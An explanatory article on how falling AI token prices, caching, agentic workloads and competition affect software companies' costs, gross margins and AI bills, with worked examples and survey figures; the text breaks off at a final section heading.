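# Falling AI Token Prices and the Economics of Building Software Companies

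## What are tokens, and where does a software company's money go?

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and writes more text, such as an answer, a translation or working computer code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies train the most capable ones, which the industry calls frontier models, and sell access to them over the internet. They charge by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. Token prices have fallen steeply since 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to an early model called GPT-3. Over the same period, the models have become good enough to write much of the code that software engineers used to write by hand.

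Both changes matter a great deal to software companies. They spend much of their money on programmers, so cheaper code might let them hire fewer programmers or build more with the ones they have. Many also put language models inside the products they sell, and have to buy the tokens their customers use.

### Tokens and the bill

Before a model processes text, a small program cuts it into tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that an English token is about four characters or three quarters of a word, so a million tokens are roughly 750,000 words, more than *War and Peace*. Spelling, capital letters and spaces affect where the cuts fall, and two models can split the same sentence differently.

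Running a trained model to produce an answer is called inference. Training comes first and is a large one-off expense, between $1 million and $400 million for a model according to Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*. Inference costs money every time, because each token takes up time on an expensive chip. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates the cost from the chip time per token and the rent of the chip. It assumes that an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, rents for $2 an hour, or about $0.00056 a second. If the chip produced 1,000 tokens a second across all its users (a round number, for illustration), a million tokens would take 1,000 seconds and cost about 56 cents. The seller can lower that cost by handling more users' requests at once, but then each user waits longer for each word.

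Prices can be close to this cost. In 2024 the hosting company Fireworks charged 20 cents per million tokens for a small version of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, and 90 cents for a large one. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, so many companies can run it and compete on price. The paper estimated that sellers were charging less than twice the chip rent.

Du points out that tokens also differ from older digital goods such as e-books and software licences, some of which people can lend or resell. Inference uses up a token immediately, so nobody can store or resell it. In that respect, buying tokens is more like buying a taxi ride.

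Sellers charge separately for input tokens, the text a customer sends to the model, and output tokens, the text the model writes. Output usually costs several times as much as input. The top models of OpenAI and Anthropic both list at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Pricing*. Many models also "reason" before they answer, writing text that the customer never sees. OpenAI bills this hidden text as output, so a customer can pay for more text than the reply they see.

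Cached tokens are text the model has already processed, which costs much less to send again. They matter because a model keeps no memory between requests. A model working as a coding agent reads files, writes code and runs tests over many steps, and each step has to include the history of the job again.

To work out the bill, OpenAI multiplies the tokens in each category by that category's rate and adds up the results:

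bill = (input × input price + cached × cached price + output × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

Anthropic gives a worked example, a one-hour session with a coding agent that reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000. On Claude Opus 5.5, at $4 per million for input and $20 for output, the reading costs 20 cents and the writing 30 cents. Anthropic adds 8 cents for an hour of running the agent, which makes 58 cents. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, at a twentieth of the input price, the reading costs under 5 cents and the total drops to about 43 cents. (The example leaves out the charge for putting text into the cache in the first place. For five minutes' storage that is 1.25 times the input price, and a single re-reading earns it back.)

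"The price of a token" can mean several things. The list price is the published price of a particular model. The effective price is what customers pay on average per million tokens after discounts, caching and their choice of models. The constant-quality price is the lowest price of reaching a fixed level of performance with any model. These prices can move separately. When a company releases a cheap model that matches last year's best, the constant-quality price drops at once, but the effective price may not move if customers keep buying the newest and most expensive model. The total bill also depends on how many tokens customers use. OpenAI warns that a lower price per million tokens does not necessarily mean a lower total cost, because models differ in how many tokens they generate to finish the same task.

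### Why software was an unusual business

Traditional software has a very different cost structure from inference. A company pays engineers for months or years to write the first copy. After that, each additional customer costs it some server capacity and the occasional support call. The economist Hal Varian's 2001 survey, *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, calls this pattern of high fixed costs and almost no cost per extra unit the baseline case for information goods. The pattern is rare for physical goods, because nearly every factory runs into capacity limits.

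The usual measure of the advantage is gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, such as hosting, support and tokens. Engineers' and salespeople's pay does not count as a direct cost. NYU Stern's *Margins by Sector (US)* (2026), compiled by the finance professor Aswath Damodaran, reports a gross margin of about 72% for listed American software companies. The figure is 34% for all listed companies outside finance, 26% for grocers and 10% for car makers.

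Private software companies tend to report higher gross margins. *Something Is Changing in the Unit Economics of Software* (Nicolo, 2026) puts the normal range at 75 to 85%. Pharmaceutical companies in Damodaran's data also have a 72% margin, for a similar reason, because developing a drug is very expensive but making one more pill is cheap. Nicolo's view that such margins made software unlike any other industry in history therefore goes a bit far.

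High margins made it sensible for software companies to spend heavily on winning customers. Suppose a company with an 80% gross margin spends about $10,700 on advertising and salespeople's time to win a customer who pays $10,000 a year. The customer brings in $8,000 of gross profit a year, so the company recovers its spending in 16 months. That is the median in a survey of 342 software companies reported by Rhomberg (2026) in *SaaS got more efficient in 2025. It also got more fragile*, an article for Aleph, which sells finance software to such companies. The survey also found that the median company keeps 84% of its existing revenue from one year to the next, before counting any extra sales to old customers. At that rate a customer stays about six years on average and yields around $50,000 of gross profit. With a car maker's 10% margin, the customer would yield only $1,000 a year and would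 leave long before repaying the $10,700.

Varian describes two forces that push companies to spend even more. Switching software is expensive for customers, so sellers compete hardest for new customers, who will be profitable later. And when the largest company has the lowest average cost, companies compete to be the largest. Investors were often willing to fund this spending.

### An illustrative company

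As an example, a hypothetical company with round figures sells a subscription product to other businesses and has annual revenue of $10 million. It has 50 staff: 20 in engineering and product, who cost $200,000 each per year; 24 in sales, marketing and administration, at $150,000 each; and 6 in customer support, also at $150,000 each. Hosting, the rent for the servers that run the product, costs $1 million a year.

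For comparison, SaaS Capital's *2026 Spending Benchmarks for Private B2B SaaS Companies* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 1,000 companies. ("SaaS", or software as a service, is software that customers rent over the internet, and "B2B" means the customers are businesses.) SaaS Capital lends to such companies.

| | Staff | Amount | Share of revenue | Median at SaaS Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
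| Revenue | | $10.0M | 100% | |
| Hosting | | $1.0M | 10% | 5% |
| Support | 6 | $0.9M | 9% | 9% |
| **Gross profit** | | **$8.1M** | **81%** | |
| Engineering and product | 20 | $4.0M | 40% | 22% |
| Sales, marketing and administration | 24 | $3.6M | 36% | 38% |
| **Profit** | | **$0.5M** | **5%** | |

The 38% is rough because it adds separate medians for selling, marketing and administration. SaaS Capital also lists costs that the invented company lacks, such as 4% for the people who keep the servers running and 5% for installation and consulting work. Those missing costs partly explain why the invented company's 81% gross margin looks a little high, although Rhomberg reports 80% for software in the 342-company survey.

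The illustrative company spends 40% of its revenue on engineering, nearly double SaaS Capital's median and well above the 27% that Rhomberg reports (down from 35% a year earlier). The example therefore overstates how much a typical company would gain from cheaper engineering. Halving engineering costs would free 20% of the illustrative company's revenue, compared with 11% at the SaaS Capital median.

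Revenue per employee (revenue divided by headcount) is $200,000, which is on the high side. In SaaS Capital's *2026 Revenue Per Employee Benchmarks for Private SaaS Companies* (2026), the median for companies with $5 million to $10 million of revenue is $152,295 if they have outside investors and $177,240 if they do not. The 342-company survey has a higher overall median of $193,000, with a quarter of companies below about $126,000 and a quarter above about $279,000 (Aleph, 2026). That median is more than a third higher than SaaS Capital's overall median of $141,125, even though the two surveys cover the same industry and nearly the same period, so any single benchmark is only a rough guide.

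Gross profit per employee subtracts direct costs from revenue first, which leaves $8.1 million across 50 people, or $162,000 each. For a traditional software company, this is close to revenue per employee because direct costs are small.

Both surveys count revenue as ARR, which for a subscription business stands for annual recurring revenue. Young companies often use ARR to mean annualised revenue, the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, that figure is higher than the revenue it earned over the past year. If monthly revenue climbs steadily from $500,000 in January to $1 million in December, the company has earned $9 million over the year but can announce ARR of $12 million.

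It also takes a while for a company to look like this one. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) covers 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021. On average, they had about 11 employees, $686,000 in annual sales and a wage bill of about $1.5 million. Investors cover the gap in the hope that profits will come with size. If the illustrative company doubled its revenue to $20 million and its hosting, support, selling and administration costs also doubled, but the same 20 engineers could still maintain the product, its profit would rise from $0.5 million to $5 million, or from 5% to 25% of revenue.

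### Tokens for building and tokens in the product

A software company can buy tokens for two quite different purposes, even from the same seller at the same price.

It can use them to build the product, by having its engineers run coding agents. The bill is then an operating expense, a cost that does not depend directly on how many customers the company serves. Rhomberg reports that the median company now spends 10% of its research and development budget on AI. For the illustrative company that would be $400,000 a year. Suppose all of it goes on tokens for coding agents. The gross margin stays at 81%, and profit shrinks from $500,000 to $100,000 unless something else changes. The $400,000 equals the cost of two engineers. If 18 engineers with agents can do what 20 did without them, the company can recover the lost profit by employing two fewer. If it keeps all 20, their extra work has to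 bring in about $494,000 of new revenue at the same gross margin to recover it.

Whether more code brings in the $494,000 depends on the bottleneck, the step that limits output. Speeding up other steps adds little. If the engineers write features faster than anyone can test them or customers want them, more code will not bring in that money. Gupta and colleagues note that pay-per-use pricing lets a startup adopt these tools with little money up front.

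The company can also use tokens in the product itself, for example in an assistant that answers customers' questions about their own data. These tokens are a direct cost, like hosting. Spending the $400,000 this way instead of on coding agents leaves profit at $100,000 but lowers the gross margin from 81% to 77%. If revenue and usage double, the assistant's tokens cost $800,000, while the coding agents can still cost $400,000 because there is still only one product to build.

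Customer support staff are already a direct cost, so a model that answers customers' emails replaces payroll with spending on tokens, which is also a direct cost. If the model costs less than the people it replaces, gross margin goes up.

Product tokens also make some customers much more expensive to serve than others. Nicolo contrasts a casual user who triggers five model calls with a power user who triggers a hundred. In ordinary software, both cost next to nothing to serve. But suppose each customer paid a flat $20 a month and each use took about 35 cents of tokens, as Anthropic's coding session with caching does. Five uses a month would cost the company $1.74 and a hundred would cost $34.80, so it would lose money on the power user.

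This affects AI-native companies most, since they are built around AI from the start and usually sell products with AI inside. Nicolo cites a survey by the investment firm ICONIQ that projects an average gross margin of about 52% on AI products in 2026. Revenue per employee does not reflect token costs. With $400,000 of tokens in its product, the illustrative company still has revenue of $200,000 per employee, but its gross profit per employee falls from $162,000 to $154,000. With $3 million of tokens, its gross profit per employee would be $102,000, and it would lose $2.5 million a year.

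## How fast are token prices falling, and why?

A company that loses money on tokens today could wait for them to get cheaper, but how long that takes depends on which price it pays. The constant-quality price has been falling by a factor of roughly five to ten a year. The list price of the newest frontier models goes up and down, and is higher now than it was in May 2024. The effective price fell by between 41% and 84% during 2026, depending on whose customers are counted, and much of that drop came from customers changing what they bought.

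### The price of a fixed level of ability

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, made the best-known measurements. On each of six benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), its researchers picked scores to track, such as the one GPT-4 got in 2023. For each score, they kept only the models that reached it at a lower price than any earlier model. They calculated a model's price as a weighted average of its input and output token prices, with input weighted three to one. Then they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices over time, which gives a constant yearly rate of decline.

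These are the record low prices for matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions:

| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The fitted line shows prices falling 40-fold a year. From the first price to the last, the drop was about 310-fold in 21 months, or 27-fold a year. The line is steeper because most of the drop came between February and May 2024.

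Across all the benchmarks and scores, prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. One of the slowest declines was in the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, which fell from $2.00 to 7 cents in 19 months. The 900-fold figure is less certain because it is extrapolated from only four prices over seven months. In that time, the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the science questions fell 62-fold, from $7.50 to 12 cents, and the 900-fold rate assumes that the trend would have continued for a full year. Epoch AI warns that the fastest trends may not last, and its data end in February 2025.

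Matching a benchmark score is also a fairly loose measure of equal quality. GPT-4 scored 33% on the science questions, a four-choice test where guessing gets 25%. On the coding test HumanEval, a mid-2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo beat GPT-4 and so set the next record low price for "GPT-4 level" coding, although few people would have considered the two models interchangeable. Developers may also have trained newer models on the test questions, which would make cheap models look better than they are.

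Epoch AI's data roughly match an older rule of thumb. In November 2024 Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, suggested that the price of a given level of performance falls tenfold a year. The price of matching GPT-3's score on the MMLU benchmark fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to 7 cents in October 2024, or a little over tenfold a year.

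The main weakness of price per token as a measure is that models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. Epoch AI left out reasoning models for this reason. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, instead calculated what each model cost to run on a whole test. They multiplied the number of tokens the model used by the lowest price anyone charged for it, so long reasoning raised the cost. They estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, using models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

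Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year on the science questions and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. The researchers attribute the gap with Epoch AI's results to counting the extra tokens, looking at a later period and including many more models. The cost fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest science scores, but only 1.7-fold a year among those with the lowest. A company that uses AI for simple jobs has probably already had most of its savings.

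For software companies, the most relevant test is SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real bugs in existing programs. The best estimate is that token prices on this test fall 4.7-fold a year, but it is based on 13 observations, and its 90% confidence interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of about 47%.

Suppose the illustrative company spends $400,000 a year on an assistant in its product. If the assistant's quality and use stay the same and the price falls fivefold over a year, the annual bill falls to $80,000 and the gross margin rises from 77% to 80%. The company would have to switch to a cheaper model to get this saving, because the price of its original model may never fall.

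### The list price of the newest models

Du used 62 list prices from 2020 to 2026 and sorted models by their price per million input tokens. Economy models cost under 50 cents, mid-tier models up to $5 and flagships more than $5. The price of economy models halved every 1.10 years and that of mid-tier models every 1.55 years.

To turn a half-life of *h* years into a yearly fall:

fall in one year = 1 − 0.5^(1/*h*)

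Prices for economy models halve every 1.10 years, which is a fall of 47% a year. Mid-tier prices fall 36% a year. Prices that halved every two years, the pace Du takes from Moore's Law for computer chips, would fall 29% a year. A tenfold fall in a year would be a 90% drop, with prices halving in under four months.

Du's half-lives are much longer than the constant-quality estimates suggest because the models in each tier keep improving. A 30-cent model in 2026 is far better than a 30-cent model in 2024. The curves also fit poorly, accounting for 19% of the variation for economy models, 31% for mid-tier models and 3% for flagships, so flagships show essentially no trend. Sorting by price is another problem, because a flagship that gets cheap enough drops out of the flagship group. Du also lists GPT-4 as a flagship but starts the mid-tier's history with it, at $30.

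Flagship prices have fallen and then risen. For a mix of three parts input to one part output, the price of OpenAI's best general model fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $7.50 in May 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic now charge $8 for input and $40 for output on their top models, or $16 for the same mix, more than double the May 2024 price. Reasoning models caused the first increase, with OpenAI charging $15 per million input tokens for o1 in late 2024. In April 2026 both companies released new frontier models at higher prices again, as Willison points out in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*.

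Then came a price war. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, lists the changes, shown here as dollars per million input, output and cached tokens:

| Model line | June or July 2026 | Late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Luna (small) | 1.00 / 6.00 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.50 / 0.01 |
| OpenAI Sol | 5.00 / 30.00 / 0.50 | 2.00 / 10.00 / 0.10 |
| Anthropic Opus | 5.00 / 25.00 / 0.50 | 4.00 / 20.00 / 0.20 |
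| Anthropic Fable (top) | 10.00 / 50.00 / 1.00 | 10.00 / 50.00 / 0.25 |

The small models fell by 90% or more and the top ones hardly at all, apart from cached tokens. (Fable has since come down to $8 and $40.)

Most of these cuts came with a new version, and a closed model's price rarely changes once it is on sale. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) recorded daily prices for 421 models between August and November 2026 and found that 76% of the models never changed price. Of the 732 changes it recorded, 97% were to open-weight models, and about four in ten returned a model to an earlier price. So a company that builds on one closed model and doesn't switch should not expect its rates to fall.

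### What customers actually pay

Several firms now publish an average price per million tokens. They cover different customers, and all have some stake in the market. Ramp sells corporate cards and spending software to the businesses it measures. OpenRouter sells developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. Silicon Data sells market data.

| Source | What it covers | Starting point | Latest | Fall |
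|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | American businesses' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic | $1.15 (March) | $0.68 (September) | 41% |
| Silicon Data | A wide mix of models, weighted by use | $2.07 (late May) | about $0.95 (late October) | 54% |
| OpenRouter | Paid use on its own platform | $0.88 (early January) | $0.14 (late November) | 84% |

The Ramp figures are from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, also reports a peak of $1.15 in March, but Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reports a peak of $1.22 in late February and a 48% fall by October. Ramp revises its data as late transactions come in, which might explain the difference. In late November the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, reported a 43% fall. But he also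 reported that Ramp's customers used 11.1 times as many tokens and spent 4.7 times as much, which implies a 58% fall if the periods match.

Ramp's index leaves out open-weight models, so customers moving to DeepSeek cannot explain the index's decline, but customers switching to cheaper models from the same company could explain part of it. The share of use going to frontier models fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September, according to Roytburg. Even if the cheaper models had been free, that shift would have lowered the average price by at most 15% (8 points out of 53). Over roughly the same weeks, OpenAI's effective price fell 38%, to 48 cents, and Anthropic's fell 22%, to 90 cents. Price cuts and caching probably caused most of the decline.

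Silicon Data's index includes the shift to open-weight models. Steve Hou, the company's head of research, told Phillips that this shift and the big labs' price cuts both pushed the index down, but he did not say how much of the fall each caused.

OpenRouter did attempt a split. Its analysts used a Shapley decomposition, which changes one factor at a time in every possible order and averages the effect of each. According to 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, these were the contributions:

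- More reuse of cached input: 33
- A shift to open-weight models: 28
- A higher share of input tokens: 16
- New models with lower launch prices: 3

凤凰网 gives these numbers as percentages of the fall, but another Chinese report, ifanr's *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户* (2026), describes the last one as 3 percentage points of the 84. Percentage points seem more likely, since the four numbers add up to 80, which is close to 84. Either way, lower launch prices explain very little of the fall.

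Caching can greatly reduce the average price of a token because cached tokens are much cheaper than others. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that a fresh input token costs, on average, nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and an output token 28 times as much. Coding agents and similar programs sent about 61 input tokens for each output token early in the year and 94 in November, according to ifanr, and the cached share of their input rose from 55% to 91%. At those prices, the average token cost 4.5 times as much as a cached token under the old pattern and 1.9 times as much under the new one, a 58% fall with no change in sellers' prices.

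By the same arithmetic, the 75% cut in Fable's cached price would save about 29% at November's average mix for agents on OpenRouter, because fresh input and output still make up most of the bill. Woolf claims the cut made the model 70 to 75% cheaper to use for coding, but that would require a job that consists almost entirely of re-reading cached input.

Prices fell less for people who use OpenRouter for short conversations with few tools. Their average price fell from 82 cents in early January to 41 cents in early November, while the average price for agents fell from $1.00 to 12 cents.

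The open-weight share of tokens on OpenRouter grew from 31% to 78% in a year, although closed models still account for nearly three quarters of spending. The average price per million tokens there is about 2 cents for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 59 cents for Claude Opus 5.5. Caching brings Opus's average far below its list price of $4 for input. OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch models. YipitData, which sells market research, describes them as price-sensitive, and Roytburg reports that only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp use open-source or Chinese models. The 84% is therefore a poor guide to what a typical software company saved. OpenRouter's split may also understate how much new models matter. In November, 84% of its tokens went to models less than three months old, so many of the cheap models that customers switched to did not exist in January.

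### Why sellers can charge less

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes of falling prices. They assumed that competition keeps the prices of open-weight models close to the cost of running them, so falls in those prices mostly reflect better technology. Among open-weight models, the cost of reaching a given science score fell 4.6-fold a year. Chips of a given speed get about 30% cheaper each year, which accounts for a 1.4-fold fall. Dividing 4.6 by 1.4 leaves a fall of a bit over 3-fold a year to be explained by better algorithms.

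"Algorithms" here means all the techniques that let a model do the same job with less computing. Developers can train a small model on a large one's answers. They can also use a mixture of experts, a design that divides a model into many parts and uses only a few for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, which cuts computation about 18-fold, according to Du. Engineers also store parameters with fewer digits, or have a small model draft text for a large one to check.

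The effect of competition shows up as the gap between all models and open-weight ones. On the science questions that gap is small, 5.3-fold against 4.6-fold. On mathematics it is 11.7-fold against 4.7-fold, so sellers of closed models may have cut their margins a lot there. These are rough numbers, partly because the comparison uses only the best-value models. Among all the open-weight models on the science questions, the cost fell just 1.2-fold a year. (Du credits nearly all of the decline to technology and nothing to chips, but Du's technology figure is whatever the other factors fail to explain, which would include lower margins.)

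Competition has clearly become fiercer. Du dates the turning point to May 2024, when OpenAI's GPT-4o offered GPT-4's performance at a sixth of the price and the Chinese company DeepSeek began selling a model for 14 cents per million input tokens. OpenAI's market share fell from 65% to 34% in the three years to early 2026. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% five weeks after announcing it. OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost, which Woolf reproduces, shows that Luna would have been worse value than DeepSeek V4 Pro at the old price.

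### Do prices cover the cost?

Some of these cuts are large enough to suggest that sellers are losing money on purpose, to win customers and raise prices later. If so, a software company that plans around today's prices is taking a risk. Phillips (2026) argues in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the industry's costs exceed what it can charge, and that the gap is growing.

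That argument is about the industry's total costs, including data centres and borrowing. A company can lose money overall and still make money on every token, because training and construction are mostly fixed costs, like the cost of writing a program. The next price change depends on whether a token sells for more than the cost of the chip time it uses.

Prices for open-weight models probably cover the cost of serving them, as *Inference economics of language models* estimated they did in 2024. Today 50 companies host DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to ifanr, at prices from 0.64 cents to 10.7 cents per million tokens. The lowest price may be a promotion, but most hosts have no model of their own to promote, and dozens of them seem unlikely to sell at a loss for long. Customers also seem to pay extra for speed, reliability and privacy, given the 17-fold spread in prices, which leaves some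 hosts room for a margin.

It is harder to tell why the prices of closed models fall. Luna's price fell 80% in five weeks, and OpenAI can hardly have cut the cost of running it that much in that time, so either the first price was far above cost or the second was below it. The first explanation fits DeepSeek's release of a reasoning model in early 2025 at 55 cents per million input tokens, against $15 for OpenAI's o1. Du takes this as a sign that the high price of reasoning came from market power. Anthropic explains one of its price cuts by saying that Opus 5.5 "requires less compute to serve than Opus 5". Epoch AI looked for but found no clear evidence that shrinking margins explained the earlier price falls.

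There is better evidence that labs have sold at steep discounts to some customers. Willison describes both OpenAI and Anthropic moving large customers, usually on one-year contracts, from "extreme discounts" to standard prices in the spring of 2026. Those customers could pay more per token even if list prices stayed the same. A company that can switch models has some protection, since open-weight models limit how much closed sellers can charge for similar work.

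### Chip rents are going up

Chip costs are no longer helping to lower token prices. Phillips reports that rents for GPUs, the chips that run most models, have risen this year while token prices have fallen. The same happened in November, when GPU rents rose while the average token price fell 39% in a month, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Phillips expects the cost of providing AI to rise further because of higher interest rates and opposition to new data centres.

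These two trends can continue together for some time, because the cost of a token also depends on how many tokens a chip produces. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, a million tokens took 56 cents of chip time. If the rent went up by half, to $3, that would rise to 83 cents. But if better algorithms also tripled the chip's output, as the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues would suggest for a year's progress, the cost would drop to 28 cents. The cost of running a model of a given quality would then halve in a year instead of falling more than fourfold. The rent would have to triple in a year to cancel the gain completely.

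Some of the savings in the effective price can happen only once. Agents on OpenRouter already read 91% of their input from the cache. Reading all of it from there would lower their average price by only another third, and that is impossible because a model has to process new text at least once. OpenRouter users have also mostly shifted to open-weight models, which process 78% of tokens there. Businesses on Ramp have barely started switching, so they could still cut their average price a lot even if no seller lowers a price again.

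## Why have AI bills risen while token prices fell?

Between early January and late November 2026, the average price of a token on OpenRouter fell by 84%, yet customers there ended up spending 8.4 times as much. They were buying 52 times as many tokens. A token bill is the product of three numbers:

bill = price per token × tokens per task × number of tasks

Total token use is the number of tasks times the tokens used per task. On OpenRouter, the price per token fell to 16% of its January level while token use rose 52-fold, so spending rose about 8.3-fold (0.16 × 52), which matches the reported 8.4 apart from rounding.

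The same can happen at a single company. A fivefold fall in token prices would cut the illustrative company's $400,000 bill for its assistant to $80,000 if nothing else changed. But suppose the company also turns the assistant into an agent that looks things up in several steps and uses ten times as many tokens per question, and customers like the answers enough to ask twice as many questions. The bill would then be 0.2 × 10 × 2 = 4 times the old one, or $1.6 million, and the gross margin would fall from 77% to 65%.

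### Why agents use so many tokens

OpenRouter classifies its customers' accounts by behavior, such as how often they call tools and how quickly one request follows another. Accounts that behave like agents sent 19% of all tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. In October, their average request contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for accounts that behave like people. Their conversations had 112 turns, compared with 6. If each turn is one request, a typical agent conversation processes about 9.7 million tokens and a typical human one about 21,000.

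Most of those 9.7 million tokens are repeats, because each step has to include the history of the job again. If a job starts with *S* tokens of text and each step adds *a* more, the total the model reads over *n* steps is:

total input = *n* × *S* + *a* × *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

A job that starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 1,000 per step reads 5.95 million tokens over 100 steps, although it contains only 109,000 tokens of different text. Over 200 steps, it reads 21.9 million, nearly four times as many.

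If the agent writes 200 tokens per step, the 100-step job sends about 300 tokens for every token it receives. This ratio is realistic, since Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* that the median call by coding agents at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received.

At the prices of Claude Opus 5.5, the 100-step job would cost:

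| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text, including the charge for caching it | 109,000 | $5.00 | $0.545 |
| Text re-read from the cache | 5,841,000 | $0.20 | $1.168 |
| Output | 20,000 | $20.00 | $0.400 |
| **Total** | **5,970,000** | | **$2.113** |

Without caching, the same job would cost $24.20. Even with caching, re-reading makes up more than half of the bill. *TraceLab* (2026) priced real coding sessions and found a similar split, with re-read text making up 59.5% of the cost, new input 29.2% and output 11.2%. The average session cost $9.70 but the median cost 61 cents, because a few very long sessions cost far more. One in a hundred cost $178 or more.

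This is why cuts in the cached price matter. Opus 5.5 is 20% cheaper than Opus 5 for fresh input and output but 60% cheaper for cached text. With *TraceLab*'s split, those cuts would lower the cost of a session by 44% for the same number of tokens. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that customers' cost per task fell by about 40%, so list prices could account for the whole saving.

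Moving a job from a chat window to an agent can easily use enough extra tokens to cancel a saving of that size. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that fixing bugs with an agent took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single question that required reasoning. These tasks are not equivalent, since the agent does work that the chatbot only discusses, but customers still pay for the extra tokens.

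Spending more tokens on a task doesn't reliably produce a better result. Agarwal and colleagues review several benchmark studies in which accuracy peaked at a moderate cost and failed attempts cost more than successful ones. Agents that got stuck kept opening the same files and retrying. Removing tokens can also raise the bill. In one experiment they describe, researchers removed 38.4% of the tokens that came from tools, and the bill rose by 6.8% because the agent took extra steps to find the missing information.

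Agents do not necessarily work without people. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) examines when businesses on Ramp use their tokens. If agents ran around the clock, Sunday would account for about 14% of the week's tokens. Its share fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card purchases. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a customer service bot can work alone and still be busiest on weekdays. But it is compatible with OpenRouter's figures, which include a typical gap of 8.5 seconds between an agent's requests. At that pace, 112 turns take around 16 minutes, so an employee can start many such jobs in a working day.

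### When cheaper tokens raise the bill

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because people would find many more uses for cheaper power. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies it to language models, arguing that cheaper tokens made it worthwhile to process documents in bulk, translate in real time and generate code continuously.

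*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a threshold effect, in which a company runs a task only if the result is worth more than the tokens cost. Suppose a company receives 100,000 emails a year, and sorting each one automatically is worth 2 cents. If the tokens cost 5 cents per email, it doesn't sort them and pays nothing. If the price falls by 80%, to 1 cent, it sorts them all and pays $1,000.

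Whether total spending rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly use responds to price. For large changes, economists usually calculate it with logarithms:

elasticity = ln(new use ÷ old use) ÷ ln(old price ÷ new price)

If the elasticity is exactly 1, use grows just enough to offset the price cut and spending stays the same. Above 1, spending rises when the price falls, and below 1 it drops. After an 84% price cut, for example, customers have to use more than 6.25 times as many tokens before they spend more. Applying the formula to the 2026 figures gives:

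| | Price | Tokens used | Spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, January to November | −84% | ×52 | ×8.4 | 2.2 |
| EconoTimes, October to November | −39% | ×1.79 | +8% | 1.2 |
| Ramp, September to October | −21% | about ×1.29 | +1.65% | 1.1 |

(The 1.29 is inferred from the other two Ramp numbers, which do not cover quite the same purchases.)

These are poor estimates of elasticity because the formula assumes that only the price changed. Models also got much better in 2026. OpenRouter dates the takeoff of agents to early in the year, when a few labs had models that could work on their own for long stretches. Open-weight models caught up later. Customers would have used more tokens even at January's prices. If better models alone had raised use 8.4-fold, an elasticity of 1 would explain the rest of the 52-fold increase, and the price cuts would not have raised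 spending.

Changes in usage also affect the average price. When customers switch from chatting to agents, they use more tokens, and their average price per token falls because agents re-read so much cached text, which is cheaper. In the formula, this looks like customers responding to a price cut, even if no seller changed a price.

*State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, concluded that demand was inelastic overall, although some very cheap models did lead people to use far more tokens. Part of its evidence is that people use expensive models such as Claude Sonnet heavily. But customers who pay more for a better model may still use it much more if its price falls, so comparing models cannot settle whether demand is inelastic.

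Phillips expects AI optimists to cite the Jevons paradox when prices fall, and points out that investors care about dollars, not tokens. Jevons's prediction was about coal, an input, and the closest equivalent for language models is chip time. If better algorithms halve the chip time per token, total chip time rises only if customers use more than twice as many tokens. Rising chip rents suggest that demand for chip time is still growing, but spending on tokens can slow down anyway if competition is cutting sellers' margins.

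### From tokenmaxxing to budgets

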